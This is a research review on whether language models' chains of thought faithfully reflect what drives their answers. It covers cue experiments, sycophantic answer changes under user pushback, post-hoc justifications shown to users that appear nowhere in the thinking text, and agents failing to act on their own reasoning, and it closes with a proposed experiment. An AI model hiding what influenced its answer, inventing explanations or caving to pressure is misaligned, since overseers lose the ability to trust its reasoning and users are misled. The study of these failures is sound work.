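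Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested it, but by only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant. He contrasts this with extra reasoning, which had no benefit, but the difference between the two is too small to show that restating the numbers works better.

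When Gong and colleagues stopped models' reasoning at 1,500 tokens, the models did better on questions about characters' beliefs. They attribute many failures of long reasoning to ambiguous stories that set off wide-ranging searches and unhelpful self-corrections. But we can't tell from accuracy alone whether shorter reasoning made the models rely more on heuristics.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) comes closer to testing reliance on heuristics, with 100 questions written to trigger specific shortcuts. In one, someone whose boat needs fixing must choose whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. These gains are in the predicted direction but modest, given that the shortcut is supposed to be the only obstacle in these questions.

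Because the puzzles in *BrainBench* are new, they leave more room for written reasoning to improve a model's answers. They replace older puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Kosinski and his colleagues used puzzles of this type in their early experiments for *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022). ChatGPT models solved most of them without written reasoning, which left few mistakes for it to correct.

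### Tasks on which thinking hurts

A learned association can also be more reliable than reasoning. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models from 2024 on six tasks. Psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people worse at these tasks. In one, the model sees 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and must judge whether a new string follows them. People can often do this without being able to explain how, and some studies find that they do worse when told to look for the rules.

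GPT-4o classified 87.5% of the strings correctly when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would give 50%. On a smaller set, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering immediately. Among the models tested both ways, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse when it reasoned. Reasoning also made all six image-reading models worse at recognising faces, and it slowed the learning of categories with exceptions to a simple rule, in one case by 331%.

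Reasoning did not cause the same harm on the three remaining tasks. It generally helped models detect logical inconsistencies, a task for which they have more relevant knowledge than most people in the original experiment had. It also helped them combine many features of a choice, because models don't have to keep the features in a limited working memory. It made little difference on a task about tilting glasses of water, where people benefit from imagining the movement. Liu and colleagues had expected the human results not to carry over to models in such cases.

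The letter-string results fit the reflective-impulsive model fairly well. The impulsive system learns regularities from experience, and a person who overrides it with a poor explicit rule will do worse. So reasoning can shift control away from associations without improving the result. But Liu and colleagues did not establish that the models proposed such rules in their reasoning and then followed them in their answers. Apsel and Jones applied the same idea to stereotypes. They reasoned that if word associations depend on similar statistical learning, a chain of thought should disrupt them too. Their null result for neutral words suggests that it does not generally disrupt such associations.

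Reasoning can also do harm on tasks that don't suit intuition. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought after every step and made the model answer, to see whether it reached the right answer and then lost it. On a set of questions about diagrams, five models lost a right answer in 3.9% to 7.8% of responses. Across several sets of questions about images, this happened in 11% of multiple-choice responses and 24% of open-ended ones. Stopping at the first correct point would have raised accuracy by up to 21%, though finding that point requires knowing the answer.

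Some of these losses may be lucky guesses, since a model that wavers between four options will probably land on the right one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more losses on multiple-choice questions, but they found fewer. They traced most losses to faulty logic or to misreading the image again, and few to arithmetic. In such cases the final answer may follow quite faithfully from the later reasoning. The model is then more like a person who talks themselves out of a correct answer than one who acts against their own decision.

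The effect of longer reasoning varies by task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, but also reports that models stay accurate with extended reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. A general claim that reasoning corrects quick answers, or that it makes them worse, would be wrong for many tasks.

### Load, negation and emotion

The human evidence is strongest for mental load, such as remembering eight digits. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tests a rough counterpart by adding distracting material to the input. The researchers collected five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on two of four tests and higher accuracy on the other two. With distractors, it was associated with lower accuracy on every test and for every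 model.

Unlike digits held in memory, which only take up capacity, a distractor gives the model misleading material that it can reason about at length. The comparison is also correlational, so the model may have written more on attempts that were already going badly. Mittal's experiment, in which five arithmetic problems made models neglect a formatting rule, is closer to a cognitive load test. But it measured whether models forgot an instruction, and it included no heuristic that the load could strengthen.

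*BrainBench* has five questions about negation and exceptions, on which GPT-5.4 did 13.3 points worse with reasoning, contrary to the prediction that reasoning would help. This result deserves little weight. Tang describes ten runs of each question but reports 300 responses to 100 questions, which implies three runs. The drop would then be two responses out of 15. The questions also test logic, and a better test of the theory would tell a model not to mention something and vary how long it can reason before answering.

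Strong emotion should also weaken reflection in people. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested emotion's effect on models in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, using a card game in which two decks pay well at first but lose money overall. Four small open models each wrote a scene meant to evoke an emotion without naming it, then played 100 rounds with the scene still in their input. On average, the emotion made no reliable difference to their choices, whereas in an earlier human study, happy players improved faster in the early rounds.

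Ho and colleagues did find effects of anger in particular settings. After a bad first 20 rounds, anger made a version of GPT-OSS-20B that kept written notes on its strategy slower to abandon the losing decks. When Qwen2.5-7B chose without writing any reasoning, anger made it settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, but the corresponding version of GPT-OSS-20B settled later when angry.

The experiment is weak evidence that reasoning dampens the influence of emotion. The largest effects on how widely the models explored occurred in versions that were not asked to write reasoning, but those effects went in opposite directions in different models, and with a dozen combinations of model and method, some differences will arise by chance. The experiment also doesn't show that an angry scene in the prompt, which is more text for the model to continue, produces anything like the bodily arousal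 that disrupts reflection in people.

### What these results can say about the predictions

Only one of the five predictions has any support, namely that heuristics get stronger when a model has less room to reason. The best evidence comes from changing the reasoning setting within the same model, which was done for defaults in Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 and for stereotypes in Claude Opus 4.1. The prediction failed in other models, so it can't be a general law. The evidence also compares some reasoning with little or none, so it doesn't show that a heuristic strengthens gradually as the room for reasoning shrinks.

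None of the experiments compared common word pairings with rare ones while varying the reasoning, so they did not test the prediction that common pairings are the most resistant to reasoning. The prediction about decisions made early in a long task is also untested, because the tasks did not ask the models to carry out an earlier decision. There is too little evidence on forbidden content to draw a conclusion.

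Testing the prediction about override also requires a record of what the reasoning concluded, which is missing. In the shopping, word-association and management experiments, the researchers compared choices and did not report whether the reasoning led to them. For example, an agent that kept the preselected milk may have written that the milk was already selected and would do. It may instead have praised the milk's quality without mentioning the preselection, which would be an unstated influence if the preselection made the difference. Or it may have decided on the other carton and then bought the preselected one anyway, which would be an override. All three cases would count equally towards the 86%.

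Halimeh and colleagues examined reasoning text in their letter-counting check. They graded only the final answers because, they say, models "routinely" list the letters correctly while reasoning and then give the wrong total. But with reasoning on, only 20 of 3,000 answers were wrong, so at most 20 could have contradicted a correct count. Nearly all of the 20 wrong answers came from GPT-5.4-mini counting the w's in "waspbewwy".

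## Whether stated reasoning and output part when pressures conflict

In experiments with cues, researchers create a conflict by pushing a model towards a wrong answer, then read the reasoning it wrote before answering. This gives better evidence of whether the output went against the reasoning than a count of which milk an agent buys, which can't show this because it records only the purchases.

### How a cue experiment works

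The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B. They then ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, which is wrong. They keep only the cases where the model switches to D and check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The mention rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

Some answers would have switched anyway, because a model's answers vary a little from run to run. Chua and Evans's research note *Inference-Time-Compute*, from early 2025, puts this at 1% to 5% of answers, compared with 10% to 30% when a cue is present. The following invented numbers show how to correct for it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions twice without a cue and changes 30 answers. If the changes spread evenly over the other three options, about 10 would land on the option the cue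 will later favour. The researcher adds the cue, 200 answers switch to that option, and the reasoning mentions the cue in 95 of them. If accidental switches never mention the cue, then:

corrected mention rate = mentions / (switches − accidental switches) = 95 / (200 − 10) = 50%

The uncorrected rate is 47.5%, so the correction makes little difference here. But if a weaker cue switched only 20 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 5, the uncorrected rate would be 25%, while the corrected rate would again be 50%. Without the correction, weak cues appear to go unmentioned more often than they do.

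Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 on models not trained to reason. Suggested answers and similar cues changed the models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of switches and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning models still seem to mention cues more often than ordinary ones. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, two early reasoning models mentioned the professor in 47% and 52% of switches, while the best ordinary model did so in 13%. A later version, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), reports that the advantage remains after counting false alarms, in which a model cites a cue that hadn't changed its answer.

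### Twelve open models and six cues

In *Lie to Me*, Young applied Chen and colleagues' six kinds of cue to 12 open-weight reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion weights. The models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, and for each question all six cues pointed to the same wrong option. Four cues were claims about that option: that the professor favoured it, that the model had chosen it in a previous conversation, that an automated grader expected it, and that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access to the answer key. Another cue placed the option in a tag labelled as the answer key, and the last moved it to first place in the list.

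Moving the option changed only 186 answers, about 3% of the runs, not far above what chance might produce. The other five cues changed 10,276. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the cue to reach its answer. Young's second method searched the text for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
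|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer-key tag | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automated grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Leaked answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the Claude judge's count, the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of weights a model uses for each token explained almost none of this variation.

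These rates depend heavily on the wording of the cues and on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks his more explicit cues are part of the reason, and his leaked-answer cue even included an instruction to use the information. The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue, probably because they measure different things. Nearly every chain named the professor, which satisfied the phrase search, but the Claude judge classified only about half as relying on his opinion.

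### What the visible answer omits

A reasoning model can disclose a cue in its thinking text, in the answer it shows the user, or in both. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the cue suggested, and searched the thinking text and the shown answer separately for words such as "professor" and "unauthorized".

| Where the cue's keywords appear | Share of cases |
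|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

So someone who read only the visible answers would find no sign of the cue in two thirds of the cases. The models differed widely: mentions of the cue appeared only in the thinking text in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 93% for GPT-OSS-120B, where none of the 819 visible answers contained a keyword. The search is crude, since its keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to match by accident in a long thinking text than in a short answer.

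Much of this omission may be due to answer format, since GPT-OSS-120B often replied with a single letter and no reasoning. Longer answers can also mislead. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text contained a medical reason for option B, but the model answered D, as the cue suggested. The explanation shown to the user was that these patients produce dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals on the catheter. This reason was added after the fact and appears nowhere in the thinking text, so a reader could recognise it as such only by seeing both texts.

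On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned its way to A, noted that the answer key had C, and wrote "I'll go with C" before answering C. Cases like this are usually not overrides, because the answer follows the last conclusion in the reasoning, even though the model first worked out a different one. Strack and Deutsch would call this a decision, however poor, because the model considered the cue and chose to defer to it. Cue experiments therefore mostly measure unstated influence, and researchers rarely count how often the final answer contradicts the reasoning's own conclusion.

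### Which cues go unmentioned

If learned associations explain unstated influence, the cues that models fail to mention should be those that prompt an answer without giving a reason. A black square next to an option is closer to a pure association than a professor's opinion, which is a claim the model can assess, especially if squares have marked the right answers in earlier examples. *Inference-Time-Compute* tested both cues, and its two reasoning models mentioned the square in only 17% and 28% of the cases where they switched answers, at most about half as often as they mentioned the professor.

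The five cues in *Lie to Me* don't follow this pattern. By the Claude judge's count, models acknowledged the cue about their own earlier answer least, even though it is a statement, like the cue about a professor's answer. They acknowledged the answer-key tag, which is only formatting, more often than the professor cue. Young proposes that models tend to avoid acknowledging that they deferred to authority or to their own past answers, while safety training has encouraged them to mention rule-breaking such as a leaked answer.

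Chua and Evans also suspect that training makes some cues more acceptable to mention, but they count the professor among the acceptable ones. Their example of an awkward cue is a user saying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Models almost never acknowledged this in their chain of thought as the reason they changed an answer. Young's two methods put the professor cue at 54% and 97%, so we can't tell from his data which view of that cue is right. Both explanations are about what models have learned to say, and both could hold even if mentioned and unmentioned cues affect answers by the same route.

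Whether a hint agrees with the model's own reasoning may also affect whether the model acknowledges it. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model has to accept or explain away a hint that conflicts with its reasoning, but has little to remark on when the hint agrees.

Newer models provide a better test. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models in August, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models gave their views on matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt revealed which side the user favoured. Sometimes a summary stated the preference outright, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails or browsing history. This material appeared either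 in the user's message or in the output of a tool. The researchers then counted how often an answer took the user's side without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those record the decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue without recording the decision. Some of these will match the cue by coincidence, because each issue has only two sides. To limit this problem, the researchers kept only cases in which the model was noncommittal without the cue.

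All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. In the 11 models that also rated the cues for clarity, the difference remained even when the cues had similar ratings. An associative account would predict this, since browsing history can bring one side to mind without giving the model an explicit statement to reason about. But all 15 models also recorded the decision less often when an identically worded cue came from a tool. The same words should call up much the same associations wherever they appear, so this difference looks more like a habit of reporting than an effect of association. Gema and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to treat tool output differently.

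Raising the reasoning effort setting from medium to high cut GPT-OSS-120B's unrecorded adoption by 5 to 12 points, while a similar change made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This mixed result is a poor match for a theory in which capacity determines whether a cue prevails, but Strack and Deutsch never meant their boundary conditions to predict what people disclose.

### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

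In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that cue experiments confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. They reason that if a model omits a cue only for brevity, at least one of many explanations should mention it. They generated 128 responses per question from each of three small models, and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains of thought leading to the cued answer would mention the cue. With 16 chains, the chance for the professor cue was nearly 0.9 in one model and below 0.5 in the other two. For answer-key tags and black squares, extra chains made little difference.

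The figure of 0.9 doesn't show that a single chain is likely to mention the cue, and a user normally sees only one. If each chain mentions the cue with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>16</sup>, which reaches 0.9 when p is only about 0.13. If all questions were alike, about seven chains in eight would still omit the professor. Under the definition Barez and colleagues use, a cue that changed the answer is a critical factor, so a chain that omits it fails the completeness condition even if everything in it is true.

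Zaman and Srivastava have a stronger argument. They took reasoning chains that never mentioned the cue and replaced the text with dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% did in one. In those cases, the reasoning must have carried part of the cue's influence. Perhaps the professor's opinion led the model to look for arguments for D, which then led it to answer D, similar to how anchoring works in people.

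If models omitted cues only for brevity, asking for fuller disclosure should also help. Gema and colleagues told their models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference between cues in user messages and cues in tool output in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the model now left more decisions unrecorded when the cue came from the user. An instruction to include all relevant factors didn't significantly help the ordinary models in *Inference-Time-Compute* either. Brevity may explain why a one-letter answer omits a cue, but it doesn't explain these results well.

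### Right reasoning with a wrong answer

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li and colleagues looked for overrides by asking a model a question and then challenging it eight times. The challenges came in random order and used tactics such as expressing doubt, appealing to experts and suggesting a wrong answer. A language model that could not see the question read each chain of thought and named the option the chain concluded was right. The researchers then looked at the first round in which a right answer turned wrong.

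In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly said where tonsillar tissue is found, and the user then asked, "Are you sure?" The model went through the options again and concluded "The answer is C," but then told the user that the correct answer was D.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. The last column is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often an override ended the model's run of right answers.

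| Questions | Reasoning | Right answers that turned wrong | Of those, reasoning still right | Estimated overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| School arithmetic | On | 4.3% | 32.0% | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between the chain and the answer, because the rate in the fourth column is so much higher with reasoning on. The last column suggests a more modest effect. On general knowledge, overrides rose from about 4% to 6%, while all other switches to a wrong answer fell from 26% to 6%. Reasoning mostly helped the model withstand pressure, and overrides made up a large share of the few failures that remained. A model with reasoning switched off also has much less text for its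 answer to contradict. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly describes reasoning as reducing sycophancy but also masking it.

These are still the clearest overrides in the literature. To see whether they resemble impulses, the researchers checked which letter the model would have given immediately after its reasoning. In 84% of the overrides, the right letter was the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. In those cases, the model went wrong only when it wrote out its full answer. Some of these errors may be due to chance, since a probability of 0.82 leaves a fair chance of another letter. Li and colleagues instead attribute them to the wrong letter the user had suggested, because overrides were concentrated in the rounds with such suggestions. Either way, the overrides fit Strack and Deutsch's model poorly, because an impulse would be expected to dominate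 the immediate response, and here that response usually agreed with the reasoning.

Some of the overrides may also be late changes of mind that the method missed. The judging model read at most 6,000 characters of each chain, so it could have missed such a change if the cut removed the end. GPT-4o agreed with 86 of 100 override labels and declined to name a conclusion in 13, but it read the same shortened text. The researchers also had the model rewrite mismatched answers to agree with its reasoning. On general knowledge, 56% of the rewrites did harm and 13% helped. They found that chains written under pressure often contained both the user's option and the right one, which suggests that the reasoning was less settled than its label implies.

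There is little evidence from other models. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was still right in 9 of its 17 switches on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4, which wrote its reasoning as part of the answer instead of in a separate block, still reasoned correctly in 2 of 9. Overrides may therefore depend on a separate thinking text. If so, the way developers format the output would explain them better than a conflict between impulse and decision.

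*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no overrides in a different kind of conflict. Models summarised documents whose central claim they would either accept or reject, and a summary should report the claim in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported as written 66.7% of the claims it would reject when it summarised directly, but only 10.3% when the prompt asked it to reason first. In its reasoning it usually argued that the source was misinformation, and its summary followed that argument. When GPT-4o failed to report a claim, its reasoning typically discussed structure and style but not whether the claim was true, so the influence on the summary went unstated. These models and DeepSeek-V3 almost never committed in their reasoning to reporting the claim and then failed to do so in the summary.

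*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It analyses 168,302 mismatches between the steps a model wrote and an estimate of the answer it internally favoured. Most were steps added after the model's answer had settled, and open contradictions were much less common. The pushback experiments may have found more overrides because the user kept pushing back for eight rounds. None of these studies gives a rate for the strongest commercial reasoning models, whose raw thinking text outsiders can't read.

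### The knowing-doing gap

An agent can also act against its own reasoning. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, and they often measure it with a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between buttons that pay out at different unknown rates. Under a standard rule, each button's score is its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often, and the agent should press the button with the highest score. Suppose button A has paid an average of 5 and has a bonus of 0.5, while button B has paid an average of 4 and has a bonus of 2. The agent should press B, which scores 6 to A's 5.5, even though A has paid more on average.

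In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues had a model calculate these scores in its reasoning and then act on them. It identified the best button in 89% of its rationales but often pressed another, such as the best of those it had already tried. This looks more like an impulse than most of the cue results do, because the model returned to familiar options after working out that it should try something else. But the study doesn't show that past reward was the cause. The model may instead have failed to carry a number from a long calculation into its final line.

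*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and two small models. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had identified the best button, it pressed that button 41.6% of the time. A version trained to read scientific papers did so 50.3% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, so the models' conclusions only weakly influenced which button they pressed. But Qwen had identified the best button in just 13.7% of its steps, well below the rate for guessing, so it seems to have seldom completed the calculation.

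Training a model to reason appears to narrow the gap between its judgements and its actions, at least for tool use. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models judge correctly that a task needs a tool with whether they then call it. It takes the share of cases with a right judgement and a wrong action, then subtracts the share with a wrong judgement and a right action. The difference was 42.6 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the reasoning version. A difference near zero doesn't prove that mismatches had vanished, because the two kinds could be equally common. The fall is still large, as one would expect if deliberation helps a model to act on its correct judgements.

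More recent work tries to separate failures to understand a situation from failures to act on that understanding. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), agents manage a shop's inventory for 26 weeks while demand and other conditions change without being shown to them. An agent may fail to notice that demand has shifted, or it may state the right diagnosis and then order the wrong quantity. The paper argues that earlier studies document the second failure but don't show how much it harms results, because they never establish how much a correct diagnosis could have improved them.

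*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also finds that some failures come from how agents turn information into action. Yet when the researchers transplanted the beginning of a chain of thought from one decision into another and forced the model to act, the action followed the transplanted text. The written reasoning evidently had a strong influence on what these agents did, even if their actions did not always reflect what they knew.

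### What models predict and promise

People often predict their own behaviour badly. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone asked whether they would risk their life to disarm a kidnapper. It argues that a language model's answers to such questions are no better at predicting how it acts as an agent.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well language models predict their own behaviour. They asked 12 models and model settings, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, how often they would do things such as abandon a right answer when a user objects. They then compared these predictions with the models' measured behaviour in nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But it was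 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", so whatever information they used was not specifically about themselves. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

A model that wrongly predicts it will stand firm hasn't overridden a decision, because the prediction wasn't a decision about any particular question. But the result does weaken one part of the comparison with people, because a model's self-description seems to express a general idea of how AI assistants behave, while a dieter's questionnaire answers express the dieter's own standard.

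An agent's promise to comply resembles a dieter's resolution. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (November 2026), a judge scored how firmly agents committed to compliance before they faced a test scenario. Every run scored at least 4 out of 5. The agents then failed to comply in 2.9% of runs with a Gemma model, 5.5% with a DeepSeek model and 6.2% with a GLM model. Because the commitment was strong in every run, it didn't help predict which runs would fail. The rates also don't show whether a failing agent forgot its commitment, reconsidered it, or still meant to comply but did something else.

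## An experiment that would separate the three views

No published study appears to have measured both a model's automatic leaning and the conclusion of its reasoning, then checked which one the answer follows as the amount of reasoning allowed changes. The design below is a new proposal, although researchers have already tried most of its parts. It adapts Hofmann and colleagues' framework, which predicts behaviour from a person's impulse, their deliberate standard and a boundary condition.

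Suppose a user asks when a tax return is due in an invented country. According to the prompt, the tax year ends on 31 March and returns are due ten months later. The user confuses the deadline with the end of the tax year and remarks that it is 31 March. The right answer is 31 January. Because the country is invented, the model can't have learned the date in training.

### The variables and the equation

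The *pull* is how strongly the model leans towards the user's answer when it must respond without reasoning:

h = log p(31 March) − log p(31 January)

If the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, the pull is about 2. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* uses nearly the same measure with the sign reversed.

The researcher can vary the pull by rewording the remark, but has to measure the effect of each wording, because a more forceful remark won't necessarily have a stronger effect. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) suggested wrong answers to five models that reason about images. A flat assertion led the models to the wrong answer in 58% of cases on average, while an expression of strong confidence did so in only 24%.

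The *conclusion*, c, is 1 if the chain of thought concludes 31 March and −1 if it concludes 31 January. The *budget*, B, is 0 for a short chain and 1 for a long one. The *output* is the date the model finally gives. If p is the probability that it gives 31 March, the equation is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>h + b<sub>2</sub>c + b<sub>3</sub>B + b<sub>4</sub>(B × h) + b<sub>5</sub>(B × c)

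| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b<sub>0</sub> | Lean towards the user's answer after a short chain, apart from the pull and the conclusion |
| b<sub>1</sub> | Effect of the pull after a short chain |
| b<sub>2</sub> | Effect of the conclusion after a short chain |
| b<sub>3</sub> | General shift towards the user's answer when the chain is long |
| b<sub>4</sub> | Change in the effect of the pull from a short chain to a long one |
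| b<sub>5</sub> | Change in the effect of the conclusion from a short chain to a long one |

If impulse and deliberation compete and reasoning needs room, b<sub>4</sub> should be negative and b<sub>5</sub> positive. Because each question would appear many times, the equation also needs a separate baseline for each one, as in Islam and colleagues' regression.

### Why observation is not enough

Fitting this equation to ordinary transcripts would reveal little about whether the reasoning affects the answer. Suppose the model's answer is fixed at 31 March before it writes anything, and the reasoning it then writes only justifies that date. The reasoning's conclusion would match the answer every time, so b<sub>2</sub> would be very large even though the reasoning had no effect. Real transcripts can look much like this. Islam and colleagues found that the rates of giving in to the user in the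 reasoning and in the answer differed by an average of only 1.4 points.

The pull may also shape the conclusion. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured which answers small models favoured before they reasoned. When Mistral-7B strongly favoured one answer to a common-sense question, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives and more often concluded in favour of its original answer. A regression on such data would attribute some of the pull's influence to the conclusion.

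The researcher therefore has to assign the conclusion at random. To do this, the researcher collects many chains that the model wrote for the same prompt, sorts them by conclusion, picks a conclusion at random, and inserts a chain that reaches it after the prompt. The model then writes only its answer. The question, the remark and the pull stay the same, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from the inserted chain. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* points out that a new turn would let the model work out the answer afresh, so the answer should follow in the same turn.

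Islam and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They selected questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and left the user's remark in place. This corrected 79.2% of the answers on competition mathematics, but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. The conclusion of the reasoning evidently had a large effect in mathematics and a smaller one in pathology. The experiment didn't vary the length of the reasoning, so it provides no evidence on b<sub>4</sub> or b<sub>5</sub>.

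Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let p(question, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain)

Roughly, b<sub>1</sub> would measure the direct effect and b<sub>2</sub> the indirect effect. They used only chains that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. When it was an answer-key tag, the direct effect was generally larger. In Qwen3-32B, chains written in response to the tag even made the tagged answer less likely.

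Wan and colleagues also gave one model's reasoning to another model that had favoured a different answer. On common-sense questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's reasoning 50% of the time when its own leaning was strong and 78% when it was weak. A model's own leaning therefore seems to matter even when the reasoning comes from another model, although the questions with strong and weak leanings may also have differed in other ways.

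### One conflict at two budgets

The table shows how often the model would answer 31 March under each view if the pull towards that date were 2, using invented coefficients. In the columns where the chain's conclusion is January, every answer of 31 March is an override.

| View and question | Short chain, concludes January | Short chain, concludes March | Long chain, concludes January | Long chain, concludes March |
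|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse and reasoning compete, unfamiliar question | 65% | 93% | 17% | 92% |
| Impulse and reasoning compete, familiar question | 75% | 89% | 35% | 80% |
| Model decides first, either question | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Task demands decide, unfamiliar question | 17% | 92% | 17% | 92% |
| Task demands decide, familiar question | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

On the competition view, the coefficients for the unfamiliar question are b<sub>1</sub> = 0.8, b<sub>2</sub> = 1, b<sub>4</sub> = −0.6 and b<sub>5</sub> = 1, and the others are zero. After a short chain that concludes January, the log-odds of answering March are 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, a probability of 65%. A long chain with the same conclusion lowers the weight on the pull from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the weight on the conclusion from 1 to 2, so the log-odds are 0.2 × 2 − 2 = −1.6, a probability of 17%.

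On the view that the model chooses its answer before it writes the chain, changing the chain makes no difference to the answer. On the view that the chain's influence depends on the task, the answer follows the chain when the model needs it for the task, however long the chain is. A bigger budget may help the model reach the right conclusion, but it shouldn't make the answer follow that conclusion more closely. Only the competition view predicts that the model will override the chain less often when the chain is longer but has the same conclusion.

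These numbers all assume the same strength of pull, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with a weaker remark. With a pull of zero, the competition view predicts that the model will answer March 27% of the time after a short chain that concludes January and 12% of the time after a long one. The stronger remark would therefore add 38 points after the short chain and 5 after the long one. As in the human studies, this difference in the remark's effect is better evidence of lost control than a rise in mistakes.

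The familiar question helps separate the effects of practice and capacity. It could be about a well-known deadline that the model can state without working it out, with a remark persuasive enough to produce the same pull of 2. In Strack and Deutsch's theory, practice makes the written steps less necessary, so the example halves the conclusion's effect at both budgets. Comparing questions at the same budget therefore shows the effect of practice, and comparing budgets on the same question shows the effect of capacity.

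The experiment should also vary familiarity separately from the number of steps. The invented country could have a simple rule or one with several exceptions, neither of which would appear in the training text. If the conclusion affects the output more under the complicated rule, practice can't explain the difference.

### What a no-reasoning answer measures

The weakest part of the design is its measure of pull. A no-reasoning answer may reflect knowledge, quick judgement and calculation inside the network as well as learned associations. Halimeh and colleagues treat the no-reasoning setting only as a functional stand-in for automatic processing, and the same limit applies to this design.

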